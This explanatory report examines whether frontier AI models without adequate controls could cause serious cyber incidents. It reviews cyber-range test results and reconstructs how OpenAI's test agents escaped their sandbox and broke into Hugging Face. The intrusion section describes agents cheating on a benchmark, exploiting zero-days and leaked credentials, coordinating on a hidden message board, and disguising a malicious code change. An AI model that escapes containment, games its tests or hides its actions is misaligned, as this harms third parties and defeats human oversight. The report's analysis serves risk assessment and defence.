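# Whether frontier AI models without adequate controls could cause serious cyber incidents and service disruption

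## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The claim is that frontier AI models, run without adequate controls, could cause serious cyber incidents and cut off services that people rely on. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and several can now break into computer networks without a person directing each step. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

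*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two interpretations of these incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw them as examples of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended, while security practitioners mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. The claim involves both failures because it requires a model to do something nobody authorised and an operator whose precautions do not stop it.

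### Agents and the barriers around them

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and leaves it to take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, the output goes back to the model, and the model writes the next command. Each run of such steps involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in the four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed in September 2026. Investigators afterwards work from the transcript, which records the reasoning and actions of one run.

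Developers usually put a risky agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems and the internet. But an agent that can reach nothing outside the sandbox is often useless. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the July intrusion that some test tasks required the agents to install software. The company therefore let them fetch it from an internal server that stood between them and the public sources, and the agents got out of the sandbox through that server.

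Getting into a system without permission usually takes either a credential or a flaw. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder in, and people sometimes leave credentials in files that anyone can read. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. OpenAI's agents used both. Installing updates doesn't protect a sandbox against zero-days, so it is sensible to put a second barrier behind the first.

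A control mechanism is anything outside the model's own judgement that limits, watches or stops what it does, such as network isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring or human approval. A model's trained reluctance to hack strangers is not a control mechanism, because it fails when the model's judgement fails. These controls are meant to keep an agent within its scope, which is the set of systems and actions it has authorisation for. For a publicly released model, they include production safeguards, which are the filters, instructions and reviewing systems that the company runs alongside it.

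### Why companies test with the safeguards off

Companies measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a complete attack. Companies commonly switch off the production safeguards before testing, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it even if it could have completed it. OpenAI did so in July to estimate the most that its models could do and design suitable safeguards before release.

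Refusals and filters also fail sometimes. Anthropic acknowledged in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that criminals continually look for ways around its protections. A developer has to test the model without those protections to learn what a criminal who got past them could do. Anthropic calls this kind of testing standard. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal".

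The drawback is that the sandbox and the monitoring are then the only safeguards left when the developer tells a capable model to attack something. The practice also limits what anyone can infer from these tests, which are good evidence of what a model can do but weaker evidence of what a released product will do in ordinary use.

### Three routes to harm

One route is overreach, in which an agent exceeds its scope while pursuing a legitimately assigned task. OpenAI's agents are an example. Stealing the answers to a test is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

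An AI agent can overreach by escaping its containment, by using access left open by mistake, or by misusing access it was given deliberately. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given it internet access. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI models also attacked real targets during the institute's tests.

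In a destructive mistake, by contrast, the agent already has legitimate access. A company might let an agent manage its database, and the agent might delete the wrong records or send so many requests that the server stops responding. The result is service disruption, meaning the loss or degradation of a service people rely on, whether through attack, overload, deletion or error. Destructive mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overreach. OpenAI reported that on 4 July its agents, which had seized administrator rights over the internal software server, knocked it offline through the volume of their activity.

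Misuse means using a poorly safeguarded model to attack someone. Much of the official alarm in 2026 concerned this. Reuters' *UK firms should take steps to limit risks from frontier AI models* (2026) carried a joint statement in which the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority judged that frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and warned of the consequences "if used maliciously". The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, went further in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open access.

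The claim is mainly about models that overreach or make destructive mistakes. In a case of misuse, the model may be doing exactly what its operator wants, and the problem is the operator. Misuse still shows how much damage the same abilities can do when someone directs them at a target. The official warnings are therefore good evidence that models are capable, but almost no evidence that they overstep by themselves.

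### What counts as serious

A convenient yardstick comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject. Its staff and the police sort incidents into six categories, which the agency set out in *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). In condensed form:

| Category | Name | Threshold | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Sustained loss of essential services, or damage to national security, with severe economic or social effects or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating technical work |
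| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | NCSC |
| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC or police |
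| 5 | Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or government | Police |
| 6 | Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

Category 3 is a reasonable threshold for "serious". An incident below it may harm an individual or even ruin a small firm, but the wider public would probably not notice. Real cases illustrate the upper part of the scale. According to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*, the agency counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's number. Eighteen were highly significant, and none was a national emergency. New Zealand's NCSC, which uses a similar six-step scale, placed two events in its second-highest category: the 2020 attack that flooded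 the country's stock exchange with traffic, and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Waikato District Health Board.

The British scale fits the claim imperfectly because every definition in it begins with a cyber attack, which excludes accidents such as an agent erasing a hospital's records by mistake. It is reasonable to rate such accidents by their effects, as if an attacker had caused them. The term "cyber incident" by itself is very broad. NCSC's *Where to Report a Cyber Incident* includes even an attempt to gain unauthorised access, so AI models have clearly caused cyber incidents, and the dispute is about whether they could cause serious ones.

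### Access, harm and possible harm

Categories 3 to 5 cover considerable risk as well as actual impact, which makes it easy to confuse three things: the access an intruder gained, the harm done (data lost, altered or exposed, services down, money spent on repair), and the further harm the intruder could have done with that access.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much these can differ. OpenAI's agents obtained rights equivalent to an administrator's over one cluster of servers, but the known harm was much smaller than that access might suggest. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face found the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models or software. The possible harm is debatable. With a company like this, the natural fear is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software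 or services they trust and install. Whether the agents could have carried one out depends on the systems and defences involved, not on administrator rights alone.

Possible harm is easy to overstate. Every company has administrators who could wreck it, but hardly any of them do. A fair estimate depends on what further steps the damage would have required, whether a defender would have interrupted them, and whether the agent's task gave it any reason to take them. The known cases are mildly reassuring on the last point. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercises they had been given. One model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, although it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the benchmark, and corrupting other people's downloads would not have helped them get the answers.

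A narrow aim offers only limited reassurance, because it depends on the assignment, and a different assignment could make the destructive step useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that OpenAI was lucky that the breach hit another AI company rather than ordinary people.

### The argument in four premises

1. Frontier models are capable enough to break into real networks, or to do great damage with access they already have.
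2. They sometimes act outside their authorisation.
3. The controls that would stop them are often missing, or fail.
4. The damage can become large before anyone stops it.

Conclusion: frontier models without adequate controls could cause serious cyber incidents and service disruption.

"Could" has to mean a realistic prospect with present models and practices, since almost anything is conceivable. "Adequate" has to be defined independently of outcomes, because if any incident showed that the controls were inadequate, the claim would be true by definition. A better test is whether the controls would still work when the model's own judgement fails, which an outsider can at least try to assess in advance.

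The routes to harm also depend on different premises. An agent with permission to delete a database can do so by mistake without any hacking ability, so evidence about break-ins is irrelevant to that route. Misuse hardly depends on the premise about unauthorised action, because a human supplies the intent.

Each premise has critics. On the capability premise, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* includes the complaint that the techniques were mundane and that a developer's account of its own dangerous model also serves as marketing. It is reasonable to suspect marketing, but Hugging Face, the victim, had described the intrusion five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it.

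The main objection to the premise about unauthorised action is that these models were told to hack something, so their conduct reveals little about how they would behave in ordinary work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and concedes that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a related point: "It's not gone rogue." Hobbhahn replied that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. The premise does not require malice, so it could hold even if Woodward is right about motive, but the objection about ordinary work is harder to answer.

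Kapoor and Narayanan object that the methods needed to control these models already exist and would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. In effect, they accept that models lack adequate controls in 2026 but dispute how long that will remain true. They also regard the control of more capable agents as unsolved. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned fellow central bankers and G20 finance ministers that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models.

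One objection to the claim about large damage is that defenders hold the stronger position, because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them. The NCSC takes this view in its 2026 annual report, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that defenders need investment and discipline to realise this advantage. Its chief executive warned of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws.

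The European Systemic Risk Board is more pessimistic about the near term. By its account, experts used to need days or weeks to prepare a working attack on a known flaw, and a frontier model can now do it in minutes or hours, while software makers have usually had about 90 days to issue a fix before a flaw became public. The FCA and its fellow signatories advised firms to consider automated defences that can keep pace. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that rogue agents were "still far from causing serious harm". This premise has the least direct evidence of the four, because nearly all the harm it concerns has yet to happen.

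## What models can do to a computer network when safeguards are off

Capability is the easiest premise to test, because a tester can build a network, have a model attack it and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been running such tests on harder and harder networks. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed. But nobody was defending that network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start, so what the result means for a real company is still debatable.

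### The stages of an attack

An attack usually continues after the first computer is breached. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks AI models as attackers, describes the usual sequence. The attacker scans the target for information, enters one machine and secures lasting access to it. The attacker then collects credentials and gains higher privileges, which are an account's rights to read, change or control things. These let the attacker move between machines and reach the objective, typically control of the domain, meaning the accounts and computers that a company's administrators manage centrally.

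Suppose an attacker gets into a receptionist's laptop. The laptop holds nothing of value, but it can reach other machines, and one of them may contain a file with a technician's password. The attacker uses the password to log in to a server, finds more credentials there, and uses those to reach further machines. Much of the work is discovery, because the attacker starts without knowing how the network is laid out. When one path is blocked, the attacker has to go back and look for another.

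Testers use a cyber range to see whether a model can string these stages together. They give the model a goal and some tools, and count the steps it completes before it reaches its limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Small error rates add up over a long attack. A model that got each step right 90% of the time and couldn't retry would finish a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about half the time. Real agents can retry, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it explains how scores on a cyber range can stay at zero for years and then rise sharply after a fairly modest gain in reliability.

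### Two undefended networks in spring 2026

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

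A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which is a later saved version of the same model, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. It published those results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Together the two posts give these success rates:

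| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview are easy to mix up, and both 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 are correct figures for a model of that name. The Decoder's headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds to the confusion. It is accurate only in that the newer version finished each range at least once, and that version failed Cooling Tower more often than it succeeded.

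Ten attempts is also a small number. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as 3 versus 6 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Stronger evidence of real improvement comes from Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and from other tests. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

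AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a separate set, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

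A precise estimate is difficult because the test set had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task. Results from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. That is some reason to believe the general pace, but not any exact number.

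AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access, so they did not test whether the models could break in from outside. The tests also did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended company systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

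### Zero Energy

AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to answer part of that question. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover a route that nobody had planted.

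The institute took care over the defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders also used threat modelling, working out in advance how an attacker might get in. Designing, building and securing the network took five months.

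AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headlines come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months spent building Zero Energy, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with writing one. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

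Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 80% of the time would have only about a 1 in 15 chance of achieving them. But all the runs took place on one network. They are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, and weaker evidence that it could break into other companies' networks, which will have different software and different mistakes. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

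How the models got in is arguably more important than the score. According to AISI, both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This network's designers were trying to keep attackers out, so the result can't be dismissed as puzzle-solving, as the earlier ones could. Those earlier tests had a planted route, which guaranteed that a solution existed and that somebody thought it could be found.

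Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has revised its forecasts upwards several times in 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing. About seven months passed between the first completion of The Last Ones that it recorded and its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

### Attacks on real software

A simulated network still contains only what its builders put in it. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, uses a benchmark called FrontierCyber to get around this problem. The targets are current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw, and the model receives a goal that the testers can check. Some challenges require it to find a zero-day, and others to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, compared two models:

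| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor but still failed most of them. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty evidently doesn't match how hard the challenges are for models. However, neither model solved any challenges in the Elite tier.

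The successes include flaws in software that people use. GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database and built an attack from it that would let someone with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular reproduced the flaw in the latest release. The model also found a way to run code inside a common browser, but the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a criminal would need another flaw to use it. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found that an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the parties responsible.

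Two smaller sets of tests help show where GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attacks with several stages, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks, it scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but its score for avoiding detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was therefore much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, at least on these tasks, which would affect how well it did against a network that people were monitoring.

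### The "Critical" threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to sort its models by how much harm they could enable. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks from them without human help. The second is that it can invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

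Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High, the level below Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. The main evidence came from assessments led by human experts. In a hardened browser, Astra chained new flaws to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

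OpenAI also reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company distrusted this score because the model may have read public discussion of the flaws, and in some cases public attack code, during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

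Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. The article argues that a benchmark no longer measures a model's ability once the model scores 100%, which seems right. But contamination may not explain the whole 61-point gap, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. A score of 39% is still worrying because many organisations haven't yet fixed recently disclosed flaws. Astra also found and used two zero-days while taking the test.

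There is some tension between OpenAI's rating and Irregular's findings. OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened targets, whereas Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both can be true if they used "hardened" differently, and the word has no agreed meaning. It can describe a browser with all its standard protections on or, in a much stronger sense, a company that has locked down every system and watches them around the clock. AISI judged that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating, in particular the condition about carrying out a new attack from a general goal. That evidence is incomplete if a hardened target must include active defenders.

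### How much easier a range is than a real network

An obvious objection to all these tests is that real companies actively defend their networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised it about the spring results, as had AISI. Zero Energy addresses the objection only in part, because it had automated security controls but no team monitoring the network and responding to what it saw. The result therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. AISI has said since April that it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but its hardest published range still has no active defenders.

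Defenders would probably make these attacks less successful. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which is plenty of time for an alert team to cut off an intruder. The models had no reason to avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra's evasion score suggests that it would often be detected even if it tried to hide. But nobody has properly measured evasion in a full-length attack, and a model that had to avoid setting off alarms might behave quite differently.

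Many real organisations also lack an alert security team. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent human specialists to attack two operators of critical infrastructure, and that they gained domain-level control at both. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to generalise from, and skilled humans may be stealthier than models, but it would be wrong to assume that a typical victim notices every intrusion. OpenAI's agents had already gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in July, on a live network with real defenders.

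Automated defence might eventually close the gap, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that it will do so soon. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold. This makes the result weaker evidence about outsiders, who must first get through whatever a company exposes to the internet. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

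The mistake matters less for this claim than it might seem to. An agent that oversteps is often already inside a network because a company put it there to work. The relevant question is then how far it could get from a limited position, which is roughly what Zero Energy measured by accident. One difference is that a deployed agent would usually have some credentials of its own, which would make its task easier.

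Zero Energy also differs from a real network in some ways that make the attack harder. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it offers fewer ways in, though there is also less to search through. The models had no internet access during the runs, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because passing one range doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability. In the spring tests, models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money or patience should do better than the scores suggest.

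AISI stresses that its results, obtained with safeguards disabled, do not describe the models in public use, where OpenAI's protections are on. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky requests, and it restricts the more permissive version to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. Training has also improved. On prompts written to get round refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the filters and monitoring to catch.

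But the claim is about models without adequate controls, and for that purpose a test with the controls removed is the right one.

### From test results to real attacks

On the day AISI published its Zero Energy result, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and summarises its practical advice that organisations expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. That would be a drastic change for firms that take weeks to install updates. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC also urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

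Real-world attackers are some way behind the tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI was making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

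This is weak evidence against the test results, because the attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Almost none of them can have had an Astra model with its safeguards off, so their reliance on old weaknesses is a poor guide to what such a model could do. It does show that being able to do something in a test is different from doing it to a victim, and that access to the best models still matters a lot.

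On the evidence up to December 2026, the capability premise is true for poorly defended networks. It is probably also true for well-built but unmonitored networks, at least once the model has a foothold. Whether it holds against an active security team is unknown. The premise also covers damage done with access a model already has. Cyber ranges provide almost no evidence about such damage, because the tests end when the attacker takes control and no one measures what it could then destroy.

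High scores also don't show that a model would attack anything unprompted, because AISI told the Astra models to compromise their target. Capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is to run, since a less capable model that ignores its limits could easily do more harm than a stronger one that respects them.

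## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted, and the case is unusually well documented because three parties investigated it. OpenAI wrote a technical report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructed the attack from the victim's side, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on the agents' transcripts. The three accounts agree about most of the events but disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, which affects how reassuring the limited damage is.

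### The test and its intended isolation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to take control of the program and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by abstatisticalconsulting, points out that the prompt asks only for this narrow kind of hacking. An agent that gets in by any other route fails.

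OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off workspace with a command line, some programming tools and access to the internal package server. It intended the agents to work without contacting each other.

According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Astra was not involved.

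In July, one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server, although the company's permissions stopped it from going much further. The same model later failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, so a model can evidently fail that test and still contribute to a break-in at a real company.

### From the sandbox to the internet

After its agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym runs on 7 July with a fresh copy of the package server. It launched tens of thousands of agents, many with budgets large enough to run for days.

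By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some of the agents were leaving messages for each other on the package server, which they could all reach. Six hours later, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up what became the main message board. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on it.

Some agents also used the package server to reach public web pages on 8 July. The next day, two agents separately gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of these agents when it tried to go online, but the agent bypassed the controls by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in the package server.

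On the morning of 9 July, the agents found a less clumsy route than the package server. Modal, a cloud computing company, was hosting an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The Modal customer who put it there had not required a login, so anyone on the internet could run code inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The agents took over the customer's workspace and used it as a base for everything that followed. Modal says that its own platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached.

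By then, several agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them to the board. The credentials let the agents do what ordinary users can do, such as upload datasets, and this was enough access to carry out the intrusion.

### Inside Hugging Face

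Hugging Face runs servers, called workers, that open the datasets people upload and process them for display. These workers had too few safeguards against malicious file contents. Around 04:40 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a worker expose some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Around 16:00, another agent used a second, similar weakness to make a worker run its commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers that served the live site.

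The agents then followed the usual sequence of an attack. One agent used its access to a worker to gain full control of the server the worker ran on. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers run as a unit. The credential let it list about 54 possible destinations and inspect one cluster as an administrator could. Early on 12 July, agents started their own programs in two more clusters, and at least one of the programs had control over the machine it ran on, so the agents could change the infrastructure as well as read it. The weakness seems to have been excessive permissions, because a machine that only had to process datasets held credentials that led to much wider access.

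OpenAI reports that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative access across several clusters.

The agents also stole credentials for Hugging Face's private network and connected their launchpad to it, which let them bypass the restrictions on the company's source code. On 13 July, one agent altered a private code repository, gave the change an innocent-looking description and proposed it for inclusion. The proposal set off an automated check that ran the agent's code, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

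noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the actions that Hugging Face recovered by day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
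| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, mainly from logs on the launchpad, so the true total is probably higher. The agents operated outside Hugging Face for the first two days and were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

It isn't entirely clear why the attack ended. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process shut them down. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the last recovered action came at 14:14. The attack had already lost most of its strength by then, and nobody knows how far it would have gone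 if the other agents had kept running.

### How the agents divided the work

Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the board's earlier activity had been about cheating on ExploitGym, and one agent with an unusually large budget had become its main organiser. While it was active, that agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

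Once the attack was well under way, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned the rest to particular "lanes". The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other on shared systems. This did not always work, and some collaborations broke down into conflict.

The board's most obvious advantage was that discoveries remained available after the agents that made them had stopped. One agent found working credentials, and others used them. Another confirmed that the second weakness in the workers would let it run commands but didn't exploit it, and soon afterwards a different agent did. A third agent collected more credentials using one that had been taken from a worker and posted on the board.

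A long attack that a single agent would probably fail to complete can still be likely to succeed if many agents attempt it. If each agent has a 3% chance of success, 100 agents working independently have about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, which lowers that chance. Sharing progress can raise it, because each agent no longer has to complete every step.

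The board also made it possible to run experiments that a lone agent would have had little reason to try. Some agents wanted to know whether crashing their own target program would cause the system to replace it with a doctored, easier version. If it didn't, the agent that had crashed its program would almost certainly fail its task. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take the risk for everyone else. Other agents set up tripwires to send information about the scoring to the board after those agents had submitted their work and stopped running.

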